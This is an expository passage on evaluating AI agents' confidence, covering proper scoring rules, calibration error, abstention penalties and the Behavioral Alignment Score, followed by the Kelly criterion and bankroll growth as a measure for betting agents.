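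Many other proper scores exist. Leonard Savage described them in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the result. Treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better, and let *G*(*p*) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster whose belief is *p*. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when *G* is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and the rewards for stating *s* are

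*G*(*s*) + (1 − *s*)*G*′(*s*) if right, and *G*(*s*) − *s* *G*′(*s*) if wrong,

where *G*′ is the slope of the graph. A forecaster who believes *p* but states *s* can then expect *G*(*s*) + (*p* − *s*)*G*′(*s*). That is the height, at *p*, of the straight line that touches the graph at *s*. A convex graph never dips below such a line, so a misstatement can't beat the truth.

For the Brier score with its sign reversed, *G*(*p*) is −*p*(1 − *p*). An honest forecaster with an even chance of being right can expect −0.25. The line that touches the graph at 0.9 has a height of −0.41 at 0.5, so claiming 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.16, as before. If the graph has straight stretches, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. This is true of a rule based only on whether the forecast was on the correct side of 0.5. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 0.6 can expect the same score from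 saying 0.6 as from saying 0.99.

### Splitting the Brier score

An agent can have a poor Brier score because its numbers are wrong or because it can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. To separate the two, group the answers by stated confidence. Let group *k* contain a share *w*ₖ of the answers, with stated confidence *s*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ, and let *a* be the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

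The first sum measures miscalibration. The second sum measures discrimination, and the formula subtracts it because a larger spread in accuracy between the groups is better. The last term is the score of an agent that knows only its overall accuracy and states that number every time. Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

| Agent | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
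|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| B | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.254 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

B discriminates as well as A, but its miscalibration raises its Brier score by twice as much as its discrimination lowers it. An agent that reported 0.5 for every task would have a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than B's. Relabelling B's confidences would remove the whole 0.084 miscalibration penalty.

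The split is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. If an agent uses many different confidence levels, each group is small, and chance differences in accuracy inflate both the miscalibration and discrimination terms. Testers therefore merge neighbouring confidence levels into wider groups, but the three terms no longer add up exactly.

### Expected calibration error

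Research on language models more often reports expected calibration error (ECE), which measures only miscalibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's number of answers. A perfect score is 0. B's gaps are 0.09 on the easy tasks and 0.40 on the hard ones, so its ECE is 0.245.

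| Agent | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.254 | 0.837 |
| C | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |

A and C have the same ECE, although only A's confidence distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. Both proper scores rank A above C and C above B.

ECE is not a proper score, and on a finite test an agent can improve its ECE by hiding what it knows. The zeros in the table assume an unlimited number of tasks. In a test of 100 tasks, chance creates a gap between confidence and accuracy even for an honest agent. A's answers fall into two bins of 50, and its ECE averages about 0.045. If A ignored what it knows about which tasks are hard and stated 0.7 every time, as C does, all 100 answers would fall into one bin, where chance errors average out more, and its ECE would improve to about 0.033 on average.

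ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent stated 0.5 confidence on easy tasks, where its accuracy was 0.9, and 0.9 confidence on an equal number of hard tasks, where its accuracy was 0.5. Its ECE would be 0.4 if the two groups were binned separately. With a single bin, its ECE would be 0, because its average confidence and its accuracy would both be 0.7. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a proposal for changing how benchmarks score abstention, Ravikumar (2026) asks leaderboards that report ECE to specify how they calculate it, because the number and type of bins can change the value materially.

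ECE is also a poor measure of how often a model makes things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show this with two extreme cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their earlier paper. A model that answers every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0 has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with the same stated confidence has the largest possible error.

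### What is the score of an abstention?

A proper score requires a forecast. An agent that abstains without stating a confidence gives no forecast, so it has no score on that item unless the evaluator assigns one. Agent C, which abstains from every item when the error penalty is 4, would have no Brier score.

Leaving abstentions out of the average creates the same problem as a win rate. If A skips the hard tasks, its Brier score improves from 0.170 to 0.09, although its ability hasn't changed. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, and agents that choose when to act rarely meet that condition. The eight 2024 models that Ravikumar compares on SimpleQA left between 0.9% and 75.3% of the questions unattempted. A model that answers only when its confidence is high may look better calibrated for that reason alone,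 so Ravikumar considers calibration figures strictly comparable only when models attempt the same share of questions.

Weather forecasters partly correct for differences in difficulty by using a "skill score". They divide a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run average for the season, by the improvement a perfect forecaster would make. If the reference is the overall accuracy on the tasks being scored, A's skill score on all 100 tasks is (0.21 − 0.17)/0.21, or 0.19. On the easy tasks alone it is zero, because A and the reference both always say 0.9. Skipping the hard tasks therefore improves A's Brier score but reduces its skill score to zero. Skill scores are generally improper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, though for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible when there are many forecasts.

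An evaluator could instead give every abstention a fixed Brier score, which would determine when an honest agent should abstain. At 0.25, the agent never gains by abstaining, because if its chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. At 0, abstaining is at least as good as any answer. At 0.1, the agent should abstain whenever its chance of being right is between 0.11 and 0.89. It should still answer when it is almost sure to be wrong, because the Brier score alone gives a perfect 0 to a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, even if the answer is deliberately wrong.

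### Averaging over every penalty

The points scheme with an error penalty does give abstentions a score, but it uses an agent's confidence only to determine whether the agent acts at one threshold. A 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish links the two approaches.

Schervish proved, under mild continuity conditions, that every proper score for yes-or-no events is the total loss of a population of people who trust the stated probability and use it to decide whether to act. Each person loses *q* by acting when the event does not happen and 1 − *q* by holding back when it does, so they should act when the probability is above *q*. People differ in their *q*, and each proper score corresponds to some weighting of the values of *q*. In Gneiting and Raftery's account, the Brier score weights all values equally. Log loss uses weights of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which are largest near 0 and 1. *Accuracy, Estimates,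 and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under somewhat restrictive assumptions and extends the result to estimates of quantities.

The same construction works with error penalties. Choose a threshold *t*, set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), and let the agent act whenever its stated confidence *s* is at least *t*. Now add up its points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each threshold a weight *w*(*t*). The agent acts at every threshold up to *s* and abstains, for 0 points, at every higher one. Its total is therefore

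∫₀ˢ *w*(*t*) d*t* if the answer is right, and −∫₀ˢ *w*(*t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* if it is wrong.

An agent can't raise its expected total score by misstating its confidence. If its true chance of being right is *p*, acting at threshold *t* gains (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive when *t* is below *p* and negative when *t* is above *p*. Overstating *p* therefore makes the agent act at some thresholds where acting loses points, while understating it makes the agent abstain at some where acting would gain them. If every threshold has a positive weight, reporting *p* is the only way to maximize the expected total.

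With equal weights, *w*(*t*) = 1, the total is

*s* if right, and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if wrong.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) as the average of this quantity. The score has a maximum of 1 and no minimum. An agent that abstains at every threshold scores 0, so a negative BAS means the agent would have scored higher by never answering than by acting on its stated confidences.

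With weights of 2(1 − *t*), which emphasise low thresholds, the total is 1 − (1 − *s*)² for a right answer and −*s*² for a wrong one. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus one point for a right answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, include both formulas among the rewards they tested for training language models. They call the equal-weight formula a "Brier-log hybrid" because it is close to half the Brier version at low confidence and behaves like log loss near certainty. Log loss doesn't fit this scheme because it would need weights of 1/*t*, which add up to infinity for any right answer, so adding a finite bonus for right answers can't convert it.

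| Agent | BAS (equal weights) | Brier version (weights 2(1 − *t*)) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.412 | 0.530 |
| B | 0.139 | 0.446 |
| C | 0.339 | 0.490 |

All the differences in the table come from thresholds above 0.5, where A skips the hard tasks and B keeps attempting them up to 0.9. B trails A by much more under equal weights than under the Brier version, because the penalty rises steeply as the threshold nears 1.

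Equal weights also penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an agent's true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 instead lowers its expected BAS by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier score, either error raises the expected penalty by 0.04. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two models each give one right answer and one wrong one. The first states 0.999 confidence for both answers and the second states 0.001 for both. They have the same Brier score and log loss, but the first model's BAS is −2.45 and the second's is just above 0. A user who followed the second model's confidences would almost never act, so its wrong answer would do little harm. Whether the asymmetry is desirable depends on the use. In medicine a wrong answer may be far worse than none, but a model that never answers is useless for brainstorming. Wu and colleagues allow other weights,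 and they prove that honesty stays optimal as long as the weights are positive at almost every threshold.

### Twelve models and three benchmarks

In a study published in April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, MedQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, are now old, so the results are more useful for testing the measures than for judging what current systems can do.

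| Model | SimpleQA, accuracy and BAS | MedQA, accuracy and BAS | AIME, accuracy and BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30%, −0.48 | 92%, 0.76 | 67%, 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12%, −0.66 | 91%, 0.74 | 75%, 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 21%, −1.30 | 91%, 0.70 | 12%, −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 20%, −1.26 | 85%, 0.57 | 30%, −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19%, −2.97 | 84%, 0.57 | 8%, −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | 9%, −3.63 | 81%, 0.39 | 15%, −6.52 |

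All twelve models had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. Larger and more accurate models tended to have a higher BAS, but on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b had a much better BAS than Llama 3.3 despite being less accurate. GPT-4o solved more AIME problems than Mistral Small (12% against 5%), but its BAS was lower (−5.06 against −1.68) because it was far more confident in its wrong answers.

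The lowest scores depend partly on where confidence is capped. Wu and colleagues capped every confidence at 0.9999 to avoid infinite penalties, so the lowest possible score for one answer was about −8.2. A model that always claimed to be certain and got 15% right would have had a BAS of −6.8, not far below Phi-4's result on AIME. With a cap of 0.999, the same model would have had −4.9. A BAS of −6.5 therefore shows that a model was nearly certain of most of its wrong answers, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

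Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium show how BAS can differ from the older measures. On SimpleQA, they had similar ECEs (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURCs (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Although both models were overconfident, more of Llama's wrong answers had a stated confidence very close to 1. Raising an answer's confidence from 0.95 to 0.9999 barely changes ECE, and it changes AURC only if it changes the order of the answers.

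Wu and colleagues also built a four-answer example in which two models have the same ECE, 0.30, but BAS values of 0.32 and −0.45. They calculated ECE without bins. With the usual ten bins, the model with the negative BAS would have the better ECE, 0.20 against 0.30, because its one disastrous error would share a bin with two right answers.

The comparison with log loss gives less reason to adopt BAS. The two scores were highly correlated across all combinations of the twelve models and the benchmarks. These models were seldom underconfident, so confident errors dominated both scores. BAS is still easier to interpret, because a model that never acts scores zero.

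Two simple changes greatly improved the scores. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Its accuracy and AURC barely changed. They also recalibrated confidences with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with one fitted to past results without reversing the order of any two. After they fitted it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Llama's ECE on another 1,000 fell from 68.1% to 1.5% and its BAS rose to 0.024. For gpt-oss-120b, fitting on 50 questions was enough for most of the gain.

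After recalibration, however, all five models tested had a BAS between about 0 and 0.03. Llama was right 19.4% of the time, and a model with that accuracy that stated 0.194 for every question would have a BAS of 0.020. The recalibrated Llama scored barely higher, so recalibration had turned a model like B into one much like C.

### Putting the penalty in the instructions

BAS assumes that someone acts on the model's stated confidence at every threshold. A tester can instead tell the model the penalty and see whether it answers. Kalai and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to change the main benchmarks that developers compete on. In the journal version, they call a question that comes with its scoring rule an "open rubric". The rule can either deduct points for errors or give partial credit for abstaining, and the two forms are equivalent. For example, deducting 3 points for an error sets the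 action threshold at 0.75, as does giving 75% credit for abstaining with no deduction for errors.

They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four then-recent models. Each model answered alone and then with a consistency check, in which it produced two answers, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives average points per question without and with the check.

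| Model | Plain accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the developer would have had a reason to include it, even when the instructions did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised the scores of the models working alone, most of all Grok 4's, because they abstained more often when told that errors would lose them points.

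Telling a cautious model that wrong answers carry no penalty can also raise its accuracy. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) because it abstained on 63% of the questions. When the instructions said that only right answers would count and that it should guess, it abstained on 1.5% and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

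The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores when working alone and would have done better by never answering. Wang and colleagues saw even less adjustment in the models they tested. Testing with stated penalties can reveal a fault that a score based on stated confidence would miss, since a model might report a sensible confidence and still not act on it. But it takes more computation, because the tester has to run the model again for each penalty, while a single run with stated confidences covers every threshold.

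One objection to stating the penalty for errors is that real users almost never say how bad an error would be, so a model could learn to behave well only when the instructions contain a number. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, and that they could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, if the test's designers could settle on suitable penalties. They favor stating the rule because how serious an error is varies with the setting and is partly a matter of opinion. If the penalty were hidden, a model would lose points for failing to guess the designer's opinion.

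Any single penalty is arbitrary, and the choice can reorder a leaderboard. Ravikumar rescored the published SimpleQA results of the eight 2024 models. OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first on accuracy and with a penalty of 1, but fifth with a penalty of 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which attempted only a quarter of the questions and got 5.7% of the full set right, rose from seventh on accuracy to first with a penalty of 2. Ravikumar recommends publishing results for a range of penalties. Any reward scheme with one value each for right, wrong and abstain gives the same ranking as some single penalty, if a right answer earns the most and an error earns no more than an abstention, so a range of penalties covers every such scheme.

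At both penalties, though, all eight models scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have beaten them. Ravikumar argues that the scoring is correct as a guide to decisions but useless as a measure of ability. A model does better than never answering only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold, and the best of the eight reached 47%. When every model scores below zero, the ranking mostly reflects how seldom each one answered. Results at lower thresholds show where each model becomes worth consulting.

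According to Ravikumar, the strongest objection to changing benchmarks is that it may be unnecessary, since developers have already taught models to abstain more often through extra training. Ravikumar replies by citing AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at abstaining. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak support for the claim that better scoring is necessary. Ravikumar says that an error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, achieved by training alone, would count against the claim. Kalai and colleagues argue more modestly that many methods already reduce false answers, but developers choose between models partly by their accuracy scores, so a method that lowers accuracy is at a disadvantage however well it works.

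Some problems remain whichever penalty the tester chooses. Answer keys can be wrong. An audit cited by Ravikumar found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and a model that sensibly abstains on a faulty question gets less credit than one that repeats the key's mistake. An average can also hide the fact that a model abstains much more often in some languages than in others. Ravikumar therefore wants results for each group to include both the abstention rate and the accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty, to show whether the model lacks knowledge or is needlessly cautious. The scheme also has no category for an answer such as "probably 1912, but check", or for a long reply that mixes solid claims with guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstain is a deliberate simplification.

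## What does the growth of a bankroll measure?

An agent's log growth, the average change per decision in the natural logarithm of its bankroll, depends on both its probabilities and its stakes. Scoring rules test only the probabilities it states, and an agent with perfect probabilities can still ruin itself by betting too much.

### The Kelly stake

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the public hears them, and who can still bet at even odds. If the results are always correct, the gambler should stake everything each time, and the bankroll doubles with every game. If they are sometimes wrong, staking everything eventually leaves the gambler broke.

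Suppose instead that the gambler always stakes a fraction *f* of the bankroll. After *W* wins and *L* losses, the bankroll has changed by a factor of (1 + *f*)ᵂ(1 − *f*)ᴸ. Over many bets the share of wins approaches the true probability *p*, so the log growth per bet approaches

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The slope of this function is *p*/(1 + *f*) − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* = 2*p* − 1, the Kelly stake at even odds. A gambler whose wire is right 60% of the time should stake 20% of the bankroll.

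| Stake | Expected gain per bet | Log growth per bet | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | $78 |
| 60% | 12% | −0.085 | 2 cents |

Expected wealth rises fastest at the highest stake, but most of it comes from a few very lucky runs. One win and one loss leave the gambler with 64% of the original bankroll at a 60% stake (1.6 × 0.4), compared with 96% at a 20% stake. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, nearly twice the Kelly stake.

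Thorp, who brought Kelly's method to card counting, gives a more realistic case in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). With a 53% chance of winning at even odds, the Kelly stake is 6% of the bankroll, which takes about 385 bets to double. Any stake above about 12% eventually drives the bankroll towards zero. Thorp also reports proofs that, in the long run, a Kelly bettor's wealth outgrows that of anyone with an essentially different strategy by an unlimited factor, and that the Kelly bettor has the shortest expected time to reach a distant target.

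For odds other than even, it is easier to work with prices. If a contract that pays $1 costs *m*, then the Kelly stake, in the form that *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) uses, is

*f* = (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

The Kelly stake, as a fraction of the bankroll, is the edge divided by the most a contract can gain. Someone who pays 80 cents for a contract with a true probability of 0.9 should stake half the bankroll. Someone who pays 10 cents for one with a true probability of 0.2 has the same edge of 0.1 but should stake only 11%, because most such bets lose. Lotteries are an extreme case. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) cites a calculation for unpopular lottery numbers with an expected profit of 82.7% on each dollar, where the Kelly stake was $65 out of a $10 million fortune.

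### When the best stake is zero

The Kelly stake is zero when the agent's probability equals the price. If the probability is lower, the formula gives a negative stake, which means the agent should bet on the opposite outcome. An agent that can't do this should abstain, and it then gains nothing from knowing that the price is too high, as *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) shows.

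The price is therefore an action threshold, as in a test with an error penalty, but the stake now varies with confidence. At a price of 0.8, a Kelly bettor with a confidence of 0.81 stakes 5% of its bankroll and one with a confidence of 0.99 stakes 95%, so a small error near the threshold costs little.

Agents should abstain more often when bookmakers sell the two sides of a bet at prices that add up to more than 1. This margin is about 5.3% in *KellyBench*, a football-betting test for AI agents by Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026). At that margin, each side of an evenly matched contest with two outcomes would cost about 0.527, so an agent that puts either side's chance between 0.473 and 0.527 should not bet.

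With three or more outcomes, the set of bets that maximises growth can include one that loses money on average. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if a horse wins cost $0.50, $0.30 and $0.25 for three horses whose true chances are 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. Only the first contract has a positive expected profit. If the gambler bets on it alone, the Kelly stake is 30% of the bankroll and the growth is 0.046. Kelly's general method stakes 47.5% on the first horse and 17.5% on the second, which raises growth to 0.078. The second bet loses 2 cents per contract on average, but it acts as insurance because the second horse winning is the most likely way for the first bet to lose. A tester who marks every bet with a negative expected profit as a mistake would wrongly penalise this gambler.

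### Growth and log loss

At fair odds, where the prices of the two sides add up to 1, the growth of a Kelly bettor is a scoring rule in another form. Suppose an agent states a confidence *s* that its answer is right and stakes (*s* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) at price *m*. If it is wrong, it keeps the part it did not stake, which is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*) of its bankroll. If it is right, it also collects its stake divided by *m*, and the total comes to *s*/*m*. The change in the logarithm of its bankroll is

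ln *s* − ln *m* if right, and ln(1 − *s*) − ln(1 − *m*) if wrong.

In both cases, the bankroll's log growth equals the market's log loss minus the agent's, with the price treated as the market's forecast. The same holds when *s* is below *m* and the agent bets on the other side. Since this is true of every bet, it is also true of the average.

If the true probability is *p*, the expected growth is

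*D*(*p*‖*m*) − *D*(*p*‖*s*), where *D*(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss a forecaster should expect for stating *q* when the truth is *p*. It is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The agent makes money when its confidence is closer to the truth, as measured by *D*, than the price is. In Kelly's baseball example, the price is 0.5 and the gambler knows the wire's true accuracy, so growth is *D*(0.6‖0.5), or 0.020 nats per game. Kelly showed that this is also the rate at which the wire transmits information, equal to 0.029 bits per game.

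Agents A, B and C now bet at even odds on whether each of their answers is right. Each agent sets its stakes by putting its stated confidence into the Kelly formula.

| Agent | Stake, easy tasks | Stake, hard tasks | Log loss | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | 0.509 | 0.184 |
| B | 98% | 80% | 0.837 | −0.144 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0.611 | 0.082 |

An even-odds price is equivalent to a forecast of 0.5, which has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Each growth figure is therefore 0.693 minus the agent's log loss. The log of B's bankroll grows by an average of 0.224 per easy task but falls by an average of 0.511 per hard task, where B stakes 80% of its bankroll on a 50% chance of winning.

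These growth figures depend on the market's prices. If the market knew the true chance of success on every task, A's bankroll would neither grow nor shrink, C's would shrink by 0.102 per task and B's by 0.328. A would know as much as before but could not profit from it, because the prices would already reflect it. The gaps between the agents would stay the same, because the market's log loss is the same for all of them. So when Kelly bettors face the same fair odds, ranking them by growth is the same as ranking them by log loss, and a tester who already has their stated confidences learns nothing from the bets.

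The bets become informative when agents choose their own stakes. Agent D gives the same answers as A with the same confidences, but its growth is only 0.054 because it stakes 60% of its bankroll on every task, which is too little on the easy tasks and far too much on the hard ones. C does better than D because it stakes 40%, the best fraction for an agent that must stake the same fraction on every task.

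A tester who records both confidences and stakes can tell which of them is at fault. D's log loss implies a growth of 0.184 per task at Kelly stakes, and its actual growth is 0.130 lower because of how it sizes its stakes. B's stakes follow its confidences exactly, so its loss comes entirely from the confidences.

### How a worse forecaster can make money

Profit alone does not show that an agent forecasts better than the market. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, the price is 0.5 and the agent believes 0.8. The price is closer to the truth than the agent's belief, but the agent can still profit by betting on the event because the true probability is above the price. With a flat stake of $1, it makes 20 cents per bet on average. If it stakes a tenth of its bankroll each time, the bankroll's growth rate is 0.015 per bet. If it instead bets its Kelly stake of 60%, the growth rate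 is -0.085 per bet, the worst result in the first table.

A bookmaker has to quote a price on everything, while a bettor picks which quotes to take. Hubáček and Šír (2020) build a trading method on this asymmetry in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. They prove that a bettor whose predictions are worse than the market's can still make systematic profits, and they train models whose errors are as unrelated as possible to the market's. A model that mostly copies the market will have a better log loss than these models but few chances to bet. So a positive return with small stakes is evidence that an agent can find mispriced bets, which is a narrower skill than forecasting well.

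### Letting forecasters bet against each other

Calculating a bankroll's growth requires a price, but many forecasts have no market. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, February 2026) proposes setting the price by having the forecasters bet against each other. Each forecaster is a Kelly bettor with a starting bankroll. If nobody holds earlier bets, the price at which all the bets match is the average of the forecasters' probabilities, weighted by bankroll. When the event settles, each forecaster's bankroll is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the price of that outcome.

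The payouts also follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. If the bankrolls add up to 1 and each represents the probability that its owner's model is correct, the payouts update those probabilities exactly as the theorem requires. This interpretation assumes that one of the models is correct, but one owner still ends up with most of the money when all the models are poor.

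Beuoy designed the method for forecasts that change before the outcome is known. In one example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball team's chance of winning at the start of each quarter. Bob's forecasts are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The team wins, and Bob and Alice have identical average Brier scores and log losses. But if each starts with $50 and they bet against each other, Alice wins $9.45 from Bob. Bob bets on the team at a price of 0.65, then lowers his forecast to 0.5. Two quarters in, Alice bets on the team at about 0.66, and Bob then raises his forecast to 0.8. Alice profits because Bob moves both times to the forecast she already held. They agree by the last quarter, so their bets cancel and the result of the game doesn't change either bankroll.

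In simulations of a volleyball-like game, Beuoy compared a correct model with a faulty one and counted how often each measure favoured the correct model. When the faulty model gave too much weight to the last ten points, bankroll favoured the correct model in 96.0% of games, compared with 73.1% for average log loss and 80.2% for the average Brier score. Bankroll did worse when the true chance of winning a point was 0.53 and the faulty model used 0.50, favouring the correct model in 76.3% of games, compared with 80.5% for both scores. When bankrolls were carried over through 50 games, bankroll did better than the averages in 61 of 110 pairings of models, equally well in 47 and worse in 2.

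For forecasters that state one probability per event, the contest provides no information beyond log loss. Each event multiplies the ratio of two forecasters' bankrolls by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. The price cancels out, so the final ranking matches the ranking by total log loss. After a typical run of 100 tasks, A's bankroll would be about 26,000 times C's. The contest also could not distinguish D from A, because its rules set everyone's stakes.

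### Betting less than the Kelly stake

Most people who use the Kelly formula stake only part of what it recommends, often half. At fair odds, staking a fraction *k* of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a belief of

*k* × *s* + (1 − *k*) × *m*.

Half Kelly thus stakes as if the true probability were halfway between the agent's confidence and the price. At even odds, B's confidences of 0.99 and 0.9 become 0.745 and 0.7, and its growth rises from −0.144 to 0.102, which saves it from ruin. A has no errors to correct, so half Kelly lowers its growth by about a third, from 0.184 to 0.126.

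Overconfidence is not the only reason for it. Errors that average out to zero also reduce growth, because overbetting and underbetting both cost money. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) works out the effect for bets near even odds. Let *δ* be the true probability minus 0.5, and suppose the agent's estimate of *δ* varies around the true value with standard deviation *σ*. If the agent bets only when its estimate is positive, its expected growth at full Kelly stakes is about

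2(*δ*² − *σ*²)Φ(*δ*/*σ*) + 2*σδ* φ(*δ*/*σ*),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With *δ* = 0.1 and no error, this is 0.020. If *σ* is also 0.1, it falls to 0.005, and the same calculation for half Kelly stakes gives 0.012. When the estimate is as uncertain as the edge is large, betting half as much more than doubles the growth.

An agent whose stated probabilities already account for its own errors does not need to bet a fraction of the Kelly stake to correct for them. If events it assigns a probability of 0.6 happen 60% of the time, full Kelly maximises its expected log wealth, however uncertain it was in reaching that estimate. If it still bets half Kelly, it is giving up growth for safety.

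The added safety of betting half the Kelly stake can be worth the slower growth. Ziemba describes a simulation in which bettors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, the median final bankroll was $17,269 for full Kelly and $8,043 for half Kelly. But full Kelly ended with no profit in 130 runs, compared with 46 for half Kelly, and its worst result was $18, compared with $145. Full Kelly multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, while half Kelly did so only once.

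### Simultaneous bets and thin markets

The formula assumes that each bet settles before the next one starts. Agents often have several bets open at once, and six even-odds bets at 20% each would need 120% of the bankroll. With only two independent even-odds bets, each with a 0.6 chance of winning, both win with probability 0.36, both lose with probability 0.16, and otherwise they cancel out. The best stake on each is then 19.2%, slightly less than the 20% for a single bet, and total growth is 0.0395, compared with 0.0403 when the bets are placed one after the other.

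Correlation between bets matters much more. If the two bets always win or lose together, they amount to one bet, and the best stake is 10% on each. An agent that puts 20% on each has staked 40% on a single outcome and will slowly lose its money. Log loss can't detect this mistake, because it scores each forecast separately and both probabilities were right. A betting agent needs to know how its errors are correlated as well as how often it errs, and growth is the only measure discussed so far that tests whether it knows the correlation.

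Large bets also change the price. Grady and colleagues recount that Bill Benter, who ran a computer-based betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, staked a fraction of the amount the Kelly criterion recommends and also limited bets that would have moved the odds. Ziemba's racetrack system calculated the effect of its bets on the payouts, but about half of the money reached the betting pools at the last minute, after the system had bet. The system lost about 7% of the money it staked and made a profit only because the operators refunded an average of 9%.

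When a market has limited depth, an agent's growth rate depends on the size of its bankroll. Suppose an agent can buy only $1,000 worth of contracts at even odds on an event with a true chance of 0.6. With a bankroll of $5,000, it can place its full Kelly stake and grow by 0.020. With $1 million, it can stake only 0.1% and grows by 0.0002. Its judgement is the same in both cases, so testers should compare growth rates only between agents with similar bankrolls or in markets deep enough to take every bet. No real market could take A's bets for long, because at A's growth rate in the example, it would multiply its money by about 98 million in 100 tasks.

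### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly rule for decades. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) concedes that, over enough plays, a bettor who maximises average log wealth will almost certainly finish ahead of one who bets differently. Samuelson still preferred to bet according to "my own tastes for risk", because finishing ahead was not the same as getting what he wanted.

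Ziemba recounts an example from Samuelson's letters. Three investors value wealth *w* differently: Tom by its square root, Dick by its logarithm and Harriet by −1/*w*. Each can split their money between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Tom puts everything into the stock, Dick half and Harriet two-ninths. These choices stay the same however many rounds they play. Tom's bankroll has a log growth of zero, but he accepts this in return for a small chance of enormous wealth.

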